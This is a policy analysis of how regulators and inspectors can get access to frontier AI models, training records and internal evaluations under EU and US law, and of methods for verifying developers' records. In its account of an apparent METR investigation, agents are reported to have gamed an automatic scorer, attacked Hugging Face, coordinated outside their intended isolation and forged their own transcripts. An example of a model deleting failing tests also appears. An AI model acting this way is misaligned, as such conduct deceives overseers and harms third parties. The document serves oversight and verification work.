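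The levels of access were derived from published research and discussions with experts, not from an experiment that gave several teams different access to the same model and compared their findings. Most of the support for deeper access therefore comes from technical experiments in which changes to activations or weights exposed dangerous behaviour that prompts had missed. These experiments are good evidence that shallow tests can miss serious problems. There is much less evidence about how often such a miss has changed a real decision to release a model. That evidence would be hard to collect because outsiders usually learn of a miss only if something goes wrong.

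### What Article 2(2) allows the Commission to request

The AI Act names only two specific means of access, APIs and source code. Article 2(2) of the European Commission's implementing regulation is much more specific. It requires the access to be appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation, then lists the kinds of access the Commission may request.

The first item is access through APIs. An API could return plain answers, word probabilities or activations, depending on what the developer builds into it, so a decision that ordered only "API access" would not settle how deep the access goes. The second item, "internal access", is not defined. It most naturally means using the model as the company's own staff do, which would probably include versions that are not on sale.

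Source code, the next item, can show how the product handles a request, including which classifiers run and when. BSA wanted the Commission to delete this item, but deleting it would have achieved little because the Act already mentions source code.

Article 2(2) also lists model weights but does not specify whether the Commission may take a copy. A developer could argue that a copy is not appropriate where testing the weights on the developer's systems would serve the same purpose. That argument should usually succeed if the developer offers a good interface and does not interfere with the tests. It would be much weaker if the developer's servers or staff kept causing the tests to fail.

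Access to the infrastructure that hosts the model would help testers confirm which version customers receive, and with what settings. Many providers rent that infrastructure, and BSA objected that they may have no right to admit the Commission to another company's systems. It also objected that thousands of independent parties may be running a model with public weights. The final text addresses neither problem.

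The Commission may also request access "to inspect and modify the system state during interaction with the model". "System state" could cover activations, and perhaps the hidden instructions, stored conversation and tools that shape an answer. On that reading, testers could change activations during a test. The phrase does not clearly cover changes to the weights, which persist after the interaction ends. The Commission's right to retrain a model must therefore be inferred from its access to weights and the open-ended wording of the list.

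Under the broadest part of Article 2(2), the Commission's access may include, "but is not limited to", every level of access that the provider's own staff have. If three engineers at a company can open the weights, the Commission may ask for the same access. AI & Partners, a Dutch business association, called employee access an inconsistent standard that depends on the provider, according to PPC Land (2026). The criticism is fair, since two companies with equally dangerous models may give their staff very different permissions. A company could also reduce staff access before an evaluation, but it would gain little, because the words "not limited to" mean that employee access is only an example of what the Commission may request.

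Providers must ensure that the access has no technical or other constraints that "materially impede an appropriate evaluation". A cap on queries that made the sample too small would breach this duty. An interface too slow for tests involving thousands of steps probably would too.

The Commission has a good argument that it can demand model versions without safeguards, although Article 2(2) does not mention them. Refusals and classifiers are technical constraints in the ordinary sense, and they obstruct any test of what a model can do without them. Some employees probably also use helpful-only versions in the company's own safety tests.

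The argument is strongest for classifiers, which the developer can switch off, and for helpful-only versions that already exist. If the developer has never made a helpful-only version, ordering it to train one would go beyond access to an existing model. The Commission could instead ask for access to the weights and fine-tune the refusals away itself, if courts uphold its implied right to retrain. An express mention of unsafeguarded versions would have made these arguments unnecessary.

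### The draft and the requests to change it

The Commission published a draft on 12 March 2026 and accepted comments until 9 April. The draft already contained every kind of access in the final list. The commenters included AI & Partners, BSA, Uuk and CCIA Europe, a trade association for computer and internet companies, which submitted *Consultation on detailed arrangements on GPAI model evaluations and proceedings* (2026). The table compares their main requests on access, and all seven of Uuk's recommendations, with the final text.

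| Request | Made by | Result in the final text |
|---|---|---|
| Replace employee-level access with access "necessary and proportionate" to the objectives | AI & Partners | Partly met: access must be "appropriate", but the employee clause remains |
| Provide a way to contest the terms before complying | AI & Partners | Not met |
| Prefer APIs, with deeper access as a last resort | CCIA Europe | Not met |
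| State the time limit in the request | CCIA Europe | Met |
| Delete access to weights | BSA | Not met |
| Allow testers to inspect the system state but not modify it | BSA | Not met |
| Require a dialogue with the provider before any access request | BSA | Not met: the dialogue remains optional under the Act |
| Strengthen the rules on experts' independence | Uuk | Partly met |
| Extend interim measures explicitly to models already on the market and to the period after proceedings open | Uuk | Not met |
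| Protect the identity of complainants explicitly | Uuk | Not met |
| Set out grounds and amounts for periodic penalties | Uuk | Not met |
| Publish summary findings and admit outside evidence | Uuk | Not met |
| Match the length of an evaluation to the model's complexity and risk | Uuk | Not met |
| Cover versions both before and after safeguards | Uuk | Partly met, by implication |

The industry groups did not get any kind of access removed from the list, but they did gain the opening sentence on appropriateness. "Appropriate" is a looser test than "necessary", because access can be appropriate for an evaluation even when something less intrusive would do. The difference may matter little in court, because proportionality is a general principle of EU law and Article 78(2) of the Act, which CCIA Europe cited, already restricts authorities to the data they strictly need.

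The Commission also strengthened its own position by adding the words "but is not limited to". The draft quoted by PPC Land lacked them, and its list ended with employee access. The addition settles a doubt raised by CCIA Europe, which had complained that the draft only seemed to leave the list open.

Uuk's request about duration probably matters more than its place in the table suggests. The Commission's decision must set a deadline for the provider to grant access, but no rule determines how long the access lasts. The Commission can include a duration among the conditions it sets, and would be wise to do so every time. A week with the weights may be less useful than a month with a good interface, since testers need time to adapt their tools to an unfamiliar model.

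### Government testing in the United States

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the main American testing body, has often obtained the kind of access that Article 2(2) covers only by implication, although no statute entitles it to any. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), within the Department of Commerce. In May 2026 it announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that developers frequently supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards. By late October the government had renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

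The announcement does not mention activations, weights or retraining, but it says that the agreements support testing in classified environments. Such an environment might hold a copy of the weights on government machines or have only a secure connection to the developer, and these two arrangements carry very different risks. Since the agreements are voluntary, a developer that dislikes a test can decline to renew its agreement.

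Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, did not change this. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), told agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to "covered frontier models" for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. It expressly does not authorise a mandatory licensing or clearance scheme.

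The order does not define "access". Either a login to the version that customers will use or a copy of the weights would qualify. The order's conditions on confidentiality, cybersecurity and intellectual property suggest that its drafters expected something more sensitive than a login, but it does not commit a developer to provide it. The order allows at most 30 days, or about 21 working days. An earlier draft had allowed 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. The European code sets a similar figure of 20 working days, but as a minimum for most evaluations.

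The framework itself may be more precise, but the public cannot check. The White House finalised it in August but had not released it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The benchmark that determines which models are covered is also classified. It measures cyber capabilities, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models meet the threshold. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises having the NSA both set and apply the standard, because no outside expert can catch a mistake. It proposes that federally funded research centres with secure facilities assess the models, while the agencies keep the final decision. Those centres would also need deep enough access to assess the models, and the order does not specify the depth of access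 for them either.

On the same day as the order, OpenAI proposed going further in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a blueprint for a federal law that would eventually require the most capable models to undergo a CAISI evaluation before public release. CAISI could recommend changes but could not approve or block a release. The developer would decide whether to release the model, and would publish both CAISI's findings and its own response. If CAISI missed a statutory deadline, for example because it lacked staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty.

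The blueprint does not set a level of model access either. CAISI would assess a model's capabilities, the effectiveness of its safeguards and the risk of the deployed system. To measure the first two separately, it would need versions with and without safeguards, but the blueprint does not require developers to supply both. For the government's own use of AI, it calls for evaluations of systems as deployed "rather than the underlying model in isolation". A developer could cite that passage to justify offering only the deployed system.

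Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology, argues that an evaluator that cannot withhold permission does not really control whether a model is released. Publication may embarrass a company and liability may punish it, but neither can undo a catastrophe. Khan contrasts the blueprint with a proposal Anthropic published eight days later, under which the government could block or reverse releases that fail its tests. OpenAI's later statement *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* calls for a shift towards preventing harm. Without the power to block releases, CAISI could help prevent harm only by persuading the developer.

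One defence of OpenAI's design is that it avoids giving one government office control over which models the public may use. A young agency that could stop releases might do so for poor reasons or because it was short of staff. CAISI's findings could also influence customers and investors, who now rely heavily on the developer's own account. But the findings would have to be credible, so depth of access matters more than it would if CAISI could refuse permission until it was satisfied.

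The deadline makes the lack of an access rule more serious. Under the blueprint, a developer that supplied a slow connection, or took two weeks to produce a helpful-only version, could use up much of the evaluation period and then release the model without penalty. Khan suggests that a missed deadline should lead to a limited extension instead of automatic permission to release. Congress could also specify the required access and start the evaluation period only when the developer has provided all of it.

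## Training logs, code and data

An evaluator with full access to a finished model can measure what it does but often has to guess why. The best evidence of why is in the records of how the developer trained the model and what the model has since done inside the company.

### What a training run records

A training run works through its data in batches. After each batch the training code changes the weights slightly, and a frontier run can repeat this step millions of times. If the developer logs which batch it used at each step, an inspector can find out whether the data included, for example, instructions for making nerve agents or the answers to a test on which the model later did well. Nobody can repeat part of a run without knowing the order of the batches. An inspector would need the data, the code, the settings, the random seeds (numbers that fix the run's random choices) and the checkpoints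 saved during the run, a package that *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) calls a "training transcript".

An inspector who wants to know which behaviour the developer rewarded in reinforcement learning needs the tasks, the model's attempts at them, the scores, and the code of the program that assigned the scores (the grader). A grader might, for example, give a point whenever a piece of software passes its tests. The scores would then rise steadily even if the model had learned to delete the tests it was failing, and an inspector would have to read some of the attempts alongside the grader's code to notice.

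Developers often branch from a checkpoint, try several kinds of further training and keep the best result. If a register records each checkpoint's hash and the checkpoint it came from, an inspector can trace the version that customers use back through the run and check whether the developer ran its safety tests on that version or on an earlier, related one.

Error logs and engineers' notes record what went wrong during training and where the team restarted. Meta published such a logbook for its OPT-175B model in 2022. Hardware failures contributed to at least 35 manual restarts in about two months, and when training became unstable, the engineers went back to an earlier checkpoint and resumed with smaller updates to the model's weights. Most restarts are similarly innocent, but an inspector would look for exceptions, such as a run that engineers stopped because the model was cheating and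 resumed with a different grader.

When staff use a trained model as an agent inside the company, the software that runs it can keep a transcript of its instructions, its written reasoning, every command it issued and every result it received. An inspector can use these transcripts to learn how the model behaves when it has real permissions, and whether anyone told it to do what it did.

### The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act

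A bill in the U.S. Congress would entitle the federal government to most of this material. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* on 29 September 2025. It would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy for AI systems whose training took more than 10^26 operations. Developers would have to take part and, on request, give the Secretary of Energy whatever the programme needs. The bill lists five things this may include:

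- the system's underlying code
- the data used to train it
- its weights "or other adjustable parameters"
- its "interface engine or other implementation"
- "detailed information regarding the training, model architecture, or other aspects" of the system

The bill does not define "interface engine". The drafters may have meant "inference engine", the usual name for the software that runs a trained model.

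A developer that failed to comply could not release the system and would be fined at least $1 million for each day of the violation. The bill sets no maximum. A year's refusal would cost at least $365 million, and unlike the EU's fine for refusing access, the fine would keep growing.

The duty to hand over records is much less precise than the penalty. The bill does not specify what form the records must take, how long a developer must keep them or where officials would review them. Training logs would count as "detailed information regarding the training", but a developer could argue that a 50-page summary would too. A developer that had routinely deleted its logs before the request arrived would have none to hand over, and the bill would not clearly make the deletion an offence. The word "provide" suggests delivery to the department, which would be difficult for a very large training dataset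 and risky for weights that the developer must protect from theft. The bill also sets no deadline for answering, so it is unclear when the fine would begin.

The list does not include transcripts from internal use. The department could still make a good case for obtaining them, because the programme must collect data on the likelihood of incidents including loss of control and "scheming behavior", and transcripts are among the best evidence of either.

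The Senate sent the bill to its Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation the day it was introduced. LegisLetter's page on the bill, *S. 2938*, listed no further action as of June 2026. If Congress does not pass the bill before its current term ends on 3 January 2027, the bill will lapse and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

### METR's investigation at OpenAI

The most detailed public example of outsiders working from such records is the six-day investigation by METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI invited two people from METR and one from Redwood for two days, and later had them back twice. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026), appeared on 26 August.

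The investigators received two main sets of records. One was a copy of more than 70,000 messages and files from a message board that the agents had improvised inside a store of software packages. The other was about 1,300 agent transcripts, including the agents' raw reasoning. The investigators also questioned nine OpenAI researchers.

OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another while they took a hacking test called ExploitGym, in which each had to break into a program through one specified weakness. The test's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of the programs cannot be broken into that way. METR concluded that about 1,200 agents found the board and used it to look for ways to fool the automatic scorer. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

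The agents also tampered with the records. They wrongly believed that the scorer would read their transcripts, so they developed a way to make a transcript show one command while a different one ran. In one transcript, an agent appears to issue a command that should print "REAL" and then pause, but the result comes back immediately and reads "SPOOFTEST". METR found such fakes in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. All of them were small and obvious trials, though METR could not rule out subtler ones. Inspectors of agent transcripts therefore have to consider deception by the model as well as by the company.

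To check how complete the transcripts were, METR picked 100 random messages from the board and searched the transcripts for the action that produced each one. It estimated that the transcripts covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. Most transcripts were incomplete, partly because resets of the agents' software environments had wiped recent activity, and none gave the times of individual actions. The check was worthwhile because OpenAI had at first supplied only about 285 transcripts, chosen by searching for signs of the break-in. For the third visit it added a larger set, chosen by a simple search for the board's address, and METR substantially expanded and revised its report.

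The transcripts were also far too long for three people to read. Many were several million tokens (words or parts of words) long. If the average was two million, one person would need about 65 working years to read them all. METR gave most of the reading to AI agents, using about $400,000 worth of computing credits from OpenAI. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model behind roughly 5% of the agents involved in the attack. One of METR's agents overlooked a large amount of data, and they often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. METR noticed no lies in their analysis but was not confident that it would have caught any.

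OpenAI decided what METR's investigation covered. It agreed to seven questions about the period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the data came from the last week of that period. METR could not investigate the agents' use of unsanctioned message boards in training, which began in May, or their continued compromise of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. METR also could not query the model behind about 95% of the agents. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes this model as an internal research prototype that the company did not intend to release. A right to inspect only released models would therefore not have covered it.

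OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from METR's report, and it cut some context about how it had trained the prototype. METR said that, except where the report noted otherwise, nothing cut was important to its conclusions. It also acknowledged worrying that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators again, and said this had affected its judgement in drafting and editing. One reader of the version posted on the forum LessWrong, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, commented that no other industry would call such a report independent. This criticism seems too harsh on the findings about the agents' behaviour, for which METR had raw transcripts and its own random checks. It is a fairer criticism of the report's scope, because the public still has no outside account of what happened in training or after 13 July.

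### Checking records that the developer wrote

OpenAI attested that the transcripts were unredacted, and METR saw no sign to the contrary. An inspector could not rely on such a statement from an unwilling developer. The developer writes nearly all the records and could easily produce a false training transcript. Choi and colleagues point out that a developer could declare that the run had started from the finished weights. It could also log the real run but omit one dataset.

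Repeating the whole training run would expose most lies, but a government that did this routinely would need to spend as much on computing as all the developers combined. Small hardware differences also prevent two runs from ending in exactly the same weights. Choi and colleagues therefore proposed that the inspector repeat only a few short stretches. The inspector starts from one checkpoint, trains on the data the developer claims to have used next, and compares the result with the developer's next checkpoint. The error is the distance between the two results divided by the average distance the weights moved during the stretch. If the weights moved 10 units, a gap of 0.1 units between the results is an error of 1%, which hardware noise might explain, while a gap of 5 units is an error of 50%, which probably means the developer's account is false.

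"Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data" also describes a test that takes less computing, which relies on a model briefly remembering recent training data unusually well. The inspector measures memorisation of a passage by taking the model's average prediction error on unseen text and subtracting its error on the passage. If both errors are 3.0 at one checkpoint, memorisation is zero. If the error on the passage has fallen to 2.6 at the next checkpoint while the other is still 3.0, memorisation has risen to 0.4, which suggests that the model was trained on the passage between the two checkpoints. In experiments on models of up to about a billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights), memorisation peaked where the true log placed the data. The developer also commits in advance to a random seed that fixes the starting weights and the order of the data, so that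 it cannot choose convenient ones afterwards. The checks could take as little as 1.3% of the computing used for the original run.

This was early work, and Choi and colleagues did not expect it to catch a developer who had hidden only a few items of data. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) points out that the memorisation test also does not reliably detect additions, because a model can show the right memorisation of all the declared data and still have been trained on other data as well.

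A proposed alternative is a tamper-evident record that software writes during training. At every step, the software logs short fingerprints of the batch of training data and of the model's weights before and after the step. Each entry depends on the one before it, so if anyone alters an old entry, it no longer matches the entries that follow. The software then repeats a random sample of steps to check that the logged data produced the logged change in the weights.

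Sampling is much more likely to catch large deceptions than small ones. If the software repeats 1% of steps and the developer has falsified 300, the chance that the sample misses all of them is 0.99^300, or about 5%. If the developer has falsified only 10, the chance of missing them all is about 90%. A supervisor could repeat more steps, but each repetition takes computing time.

Liu and Sharma tested the system on models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. At the largest size, training took at most 19% longer. The practical version of the system relies on a disguised program that runs on the developer's own machines, and it assumes that the developer cannot forge this program. That is a strong assumption about a company with skilled security engineers and full control of the hardware. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a report from the Machine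 Intelligence Research Institute, suggests that individual chips could occasionally save signed snapshots of the weights in their memory, which inspectors could compare with the developer's account. The report estimates that this would take one to five years to develop.

With a zero-knowledge proof, a developer can show that it carried out a calculation correctly without revealing the data or the weights. The obstacle is the time needed to produce the proof. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites a system that needs about 15 minutes to prove one training step of a small image-recognition model. At that rate, proving a run of a million steps would take more than 28 years. The paper describes such proofs as impractical for large language models and instead proves a finished model's test score. The developer commits to a checkpoint, the inspector then chooses test questions, and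 the developer proves what score the checkpoint achieves on them. For a model with 13 billion parameters, the operations measured in the paper took 131 seconds to prove. An inspector could use this method to confirm a claimed test result, but not to learn which data produced the weights.

In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (June 2026), Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang propose a way for a developer to prove how it trained a frontier-scale model. Before the run, the developer would publish hashes of its dataset, starting weights and model design. During the run, devices controlled by an auditor would record hashes of the traffic between machines, so that the developer could not fabricate a run. The auditor would then pick steps at random, and the developer would have to prove that the declared procedure had produced the recorded traffic. For a model with 405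 billion parameters, they estimate this would add 2 to 10% to the cost of training.

These figures are mostly projections, and Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect a usable proof of concept to take about three years. The design does not yet cover reinforcement learning, so even if it worked as planned, supervisors could not use it to establish which behaviours a developer had rewarded. It also depends on what the developer keeps. One copy of such a model's weights is about 810 gigabytes, so saving every step of a million-step run would need 810 petabytes. The developer would instead have to keep occasional checkpoints and everything needed to recreate the steps between them. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill has no rule on retention, so a law like it would not guarantee that developers kept these records.

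Nobody has publicly shown any of these methods working on a frontier training run, but a supervisor could still use their simplest element. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* proposes that the developer keep the confidential records and give the inspector only their hashes, until the inspector asks to examine a random sample. The full system is a draft for agreements between rival states and needs monitoring devices in the data centre, but a developer could start sending a supervisor a daily hash of its training logs and agent transcripts almost immediately. The hashes would reveal nothing about the contents but would let the supervisor detect any later change to an entry. The developer could still write a false entry in the first place, so the supervisor would need to compare the logs with records from other systems, as METR did with the message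 board.

### Whether inspectors need to see the training methods

Some supporters of close supervision would exclude training algorithms from inspections. These algorithms are among a developer's most valuable secrets, since a competitor that learned them could train a better model for the same money. On this view, a supervisor mainly needs to know whether a model is dangerous, and can usually learn more about that from the model's behaviour, its written reasoning and tests with its safeguards removed. Supervisors would occasionally need training data, for instance to check for a planted backdoor, but would rarely need the algorithms. Strong legal protection for trade secrets would not change this argument, because it would not make the algorithms more useful to inspectors.

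The Hugging Face incident is a good argument against a complete exclusion. One researcher told METR that the agents had learned in training to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, which might explain why they took instructions from the message board. METR could not pursue this because the origins of the behaviour were out of scope. A month earlier, it had proposed that companies log such incidents systematically and open the most serious ones to deeper investigation, including of how the behaviour had arisen in training (The Decoder, *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*). In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), also wants embedded evaluators to help assess "training pipelines and processes" as well as finished models.

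Much of the disagreement comes from treating all information about training as equally secret. To investigate why agents obeyed strangers on a message board, for example, an inspector needs the tasks, the grader and a sample of rewarded attempts, but seldom needs the techniques that made the run faster or cheaper. Sometimes this information is hard to separate, because a new way of assigning rewards can be both a commercial advantage and the cause of the problem. The inspector could then be allowed to read the relevant code, but only on the developer's premises and only after an incident or a worrying test result.

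## Internal evaluations and safety records

A developer's internal files contain the evidence behind its published test results and record what managers concluded and who decided to go ahead. An inspector with only a few days would probably do best to start with these files, since they show which dangers the developer already knew about.

### What the files contain

A dangerous-capability test measures how much a model could help with tasks such as making a biological weapon or breaking into a company's network. A complete file for such a test contains the questions, raw answers, scoring rule, exact model version, number of attempts and tools the model could use. It should also include the runs that the developer chose not to report, because publishing only the lowest score from five runs with different settings would mislead readers even if that score were accurate.

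A safety case is a written argument that a model is safe enough for a particular use. It usually rests on the claim that the model lacks a dangerous ability, or that safeguards will stop people from using that ability. The first claim fails if testers did not try hard enough to bring the ability out, and the second if nobody skilled tried to get round the safeguards. Earlier drafts can be more useful than the final version because they may contain colleagues' objections that the author later deleted without answering.

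Incident reports describe what went wrong, when staff noticed and what they did about it. An inspector can compare them with the developer's safety case, since an incident often disproves one of its assumptions. The Hugging Face break-in, for instance, would have disproved any safety case that relied on OpenAI's models staying inside their test environment.

Decision records show who approved a model's release or internal use, what they had read and what conditions they set. If the dates show that executives approved a release on Monday but received the last test results on Wednesday, those results cannot have influenced the decision.

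### Checking one claim

Suppose a developer has promised extra safeguards for any model that can answer more than 20% of a set of hard questions about engineering viruses. It reports that its new model answered 12% of 200 questions, and it releases the model without those safeguards. (The figures in this example are invented.)

The inspector first reads the raw results. The scoring program marked 24 answers correct, so the company reported the number accurately. But the model refused 70 questions, and the program counted each refusal as wrong. Of the 130 questions the model tried to answer, it got about 18% right.

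The inspector then finds that the test code allowed one attempt per question and no internet search, although customers would have unlimited attempts and a search tool. The file also shows that the company tested a version from three weeks before the release. An engineer explains that the team meant to repeat the test but ran out of time. These findings suggest that 12% is more like a minimum than an estimate, though they don't prove that the real figure is above 20%.

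Finally, the inspector reruns the test on the released version with its safeguards removed, and the model answers 46 of the 200 questions (23%) correctly. With so few questions, chance could account for about six percentage points either way, so the model's true ability might still be below the threshold. If the inspector adds 800 similar questions and the score stays at 23%, the margin shrinks to less than three points and the developer's conclusion no longer holds.

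The inspector needed the records to read the results. Examining the method also required the test code and someone to explain it, and the rerun required the model and computing time. An inspector with a right only to records would have doubted the 12% figure but could not have shown that the model was over the threshold.

### Who the FRONTIER Act covers

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925, 2026), a bill now in Congress, would give private inspectors a right to most of this material. It has three tiers of duties, each adding to the one before. Its financial tests cover the previous 36 months and include affiliated companies.

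| Tier | Test | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun training, a model using more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model it deploys; report serious incidents |
| Large frontier developer | Also has revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | Publish and follow a safety framework; undergo an annual audit; send regular summaries of the risks from internal use |
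| Very large frontier developer | Also has revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Submit to continuing assessment by a licensed verifier |

A company must meet both financial tests to enter a higher tier. A company that had spent $15 billion on training but earned almost nothing would therefore stay in the lowest tier, with no audit and no verifier. If it also kept its model for internal use, it would have to give the government little more than incident reports. Officials could raise the thresholds by regulation but not lower them, so only Congress could close this gap.

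*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint for a federal law from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), avoids the problem because it has no revenue test. It would cover any developer that has trained a model with at least 10^26 operations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year, though ARI concedes that computing power is an imperfect guide to what a model can do.

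### The annual audit and the licensed verifier

Under section 4(c) of the bill, a large developer must hire a third party every year to audit whether it has followed its own safety framework. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay may not depend on the findings. The developer must give the auditor timely access to all the materials, records, staff and systems that the audit reasonably requires, though it may insist on security rules.

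An audit of this kind can show that a company broke a promise, but not that the promise was good enough. If the company in the example had promised only "appropriate testing", the auditor might have had to pass it. The bill partly addresses this by having the government set minimum requirements for frameworks within 180 days of enactment.

Section 5 also requires very large developers to retain an independent verification organisation licensed by a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The verifier judges whether the company's framework, governance, monitoring and corrections are adequate, including for models that only its own staff use. They are adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The bill defines that risk as a foreseeable and material chance that the model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than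 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage. The harm must result from the model helping with weapons, committing attacks or crimes without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

Section 5(e) entitles the verifier to timely access "upon request" to unredacted materials, records, personnel and systems. The verifier therefore has to tell the company what it wants to see, and the company can take as long as "timely" permits, which the bill does not define in days. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from the office of Rep. Trahan, one of the bill's sponsors, describes the access as "at any time". Under that wording, a verifier could reasonably ask for a permanent login and browse the evaluation files without saying what it was looking for. Courts would apply the bill's own words, however, and section 5 uses "at any time" for the Under Secretary's power to order an extra assessment.

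The bill does not define "systems" either. The word should include the models themselves, since a verifier could not otherwise rerun a test. A developer could argue that it excludes them, because another section, on state laws, expressly refers to access to "an AI model, model weights, training data, source code, evaluation results". That argument is fairly weak, since one stated purpose of an extra assessment is to reproduce earlier findings. The Under Secretary could settle the matter in the minimum requirements for assessments, which the bill also leaves to regulation.

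If a developer refuses access, the verifier can refer the case to the Attorney General, who may sue for up to $1 million per violation per day and for a court order to comply. But a lawsuit is slow, and the developer can argue that the requested file was not "reasonably necessary". The bill gives the Under Secretary 30 days to decide disputes about redactions but has no such procedure for disputes about access.

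The verifier must also describe in its report any material limit on its scope, access or information. This duty may discourage refusals more than the fine does. The report goes to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer cannot soften the passage about what it withheld. The public receives a redacted version. Section 4(c) is weaker because an auditor must describe its methods and the kind of information it reviewed, but has no express duty to report what the company refused to show.

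The verifier decides how often to report, but must report at least every six months. If it submits a report on 1 March, the developer has until 15 March to describe its corrective action, and the verifier then has a week to judge whether that action is adequate. By 31 March the developer must send the Under Secretary a summary with the verifier's opinion and publish its redacted copy of the report. Because a company may change its models every few weeks, the bill also requires supplements between reports. The verifier must report within seven days if it concludes that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds, and must alert the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours if it finds an imminent catastrophic risk.

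### What the government itself could see

The bill gives government officials no power to enter a developer's premises, search its evaluation files, question its staff or test its models. The government would mainly receive reports. Large developers would send the Under Secretary summaries of the risks from internal use, on much the same schedule as in California. All frontier developers would report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it had happened. Such incidents include theft of model weights, loss of control of a model, and a model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring, if the deception occurs outside a test and shows a materially higher risk.

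Section 5(n) comes closest to giving the government a right to unpublished evaluations. On request, the developer and the verifier must give the Under Secretary and the Attorney General the unredacted assessment report and its "supporting materials". Officials could ask to see the raw answers to the virus questions if the verifier had relied on them, but answers it had never looked at would hardly count as supporting materials, and officials would have no clear right to them. What the government can see of a very large developer therefore depends on what the verifier, a private firm, chose to examine. For a merely large developer, the government would receive the audit report but would have no right to the materials behind it.

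The penalties have a gap here as well, because 5(n) is not on the bill's list of duties whose breach can lead to a fine under section 5. The Attorney General could still ask a court to order compliance, and the Under Secretary would have to revoke the licence of a verifier that failed to hand over the materials.

The Under Secretary can order an extra assessment to reproduce a finding, check a correction or follow up an incident, which partly makes up for the lack of direct access. In the example, officials who doubted the 12% could have a verifier run the test again, although they would not run it themselves.

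The lack of access matters most in an emergency. Under section 8, the Secretary of Commerce may suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order lasts up to 45 days, and a final one lasts 90 days and can be renewed. If the Secretary has published methods for judging such a risk, officials must apply them before a final order, but the bill gives officials no right to obtain the model or collect the evidence themselves. They would have to rely on a verifier's work or on the voluntary testing agreements that developers already have with the government.

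Germer (2026) makes a different criticism in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, arguing that oversight begins too late without records made at the time and truly independent verification. The criticism about records applies to the bill. Developers and verifiers must keep assessment reports and supporting materials for five years, but the bill does not expressly require a developer to keep its raw test results before a verifier asks for them. The company in the example could have kept its score of 12% and deleted the answers.

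### The bill's prospects

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the bill on 23 July 2026 with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and four other members. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes it as a stand-alone version of part of a broader proposal, the Great American AI Act. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed no action by September beyond referral to two House committees. Like the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, the bill will lapse in January unless Congress passes it first.

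OpenAI backed "parts of" the bill in September. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reported that the company had never before supported a federal requirement for third-party assessment. This partial support may not extend to the emergency orders, since a company could welcome the audits, or the limits on state law, without accepting those orders.

If the sponsors try again next year, they may find more support in Congress than in the White House. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) expects members to want strict rules. Londono also points out that a law would have to survive a veto from an administration that prefers light regulation, and sees this as an opportunity for a modest law. A bill that relies on private verifiers is probably easier to present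 as modest than one that sends in federal inspectors.

### What the state laws open up

Three states, California, New York and Illinois, have enacted laws on frontier AI. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (October 2026) compares these laws and groups them around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. A developer can meet all three duties without letting anyone outside the company read an unpublished evaluation. Illinois also requires an audit, which makes it the only one of the three that comes close to giving an outsider access to internal records.

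| Law or bill | What the developer must provide | Who could see unpublished evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | A published framework, incident reports, and summaries of risk from internal use | No one, under these duties |
| New York, RAISE Act | A published framework and incident reports | No one, under these duties |
| Illinois, SB 315 | A published framework, incident reports and an annual audit | A private auditor, as far as the audit requires |
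| Massachusetts Senate bill | A published framework | No one, under this duty |
| FRONTIER Act | All of the above, plus six-monthly assessments for the largest developers | Private auditors and verifiers; federal officials, for a verifier's supporting materials |

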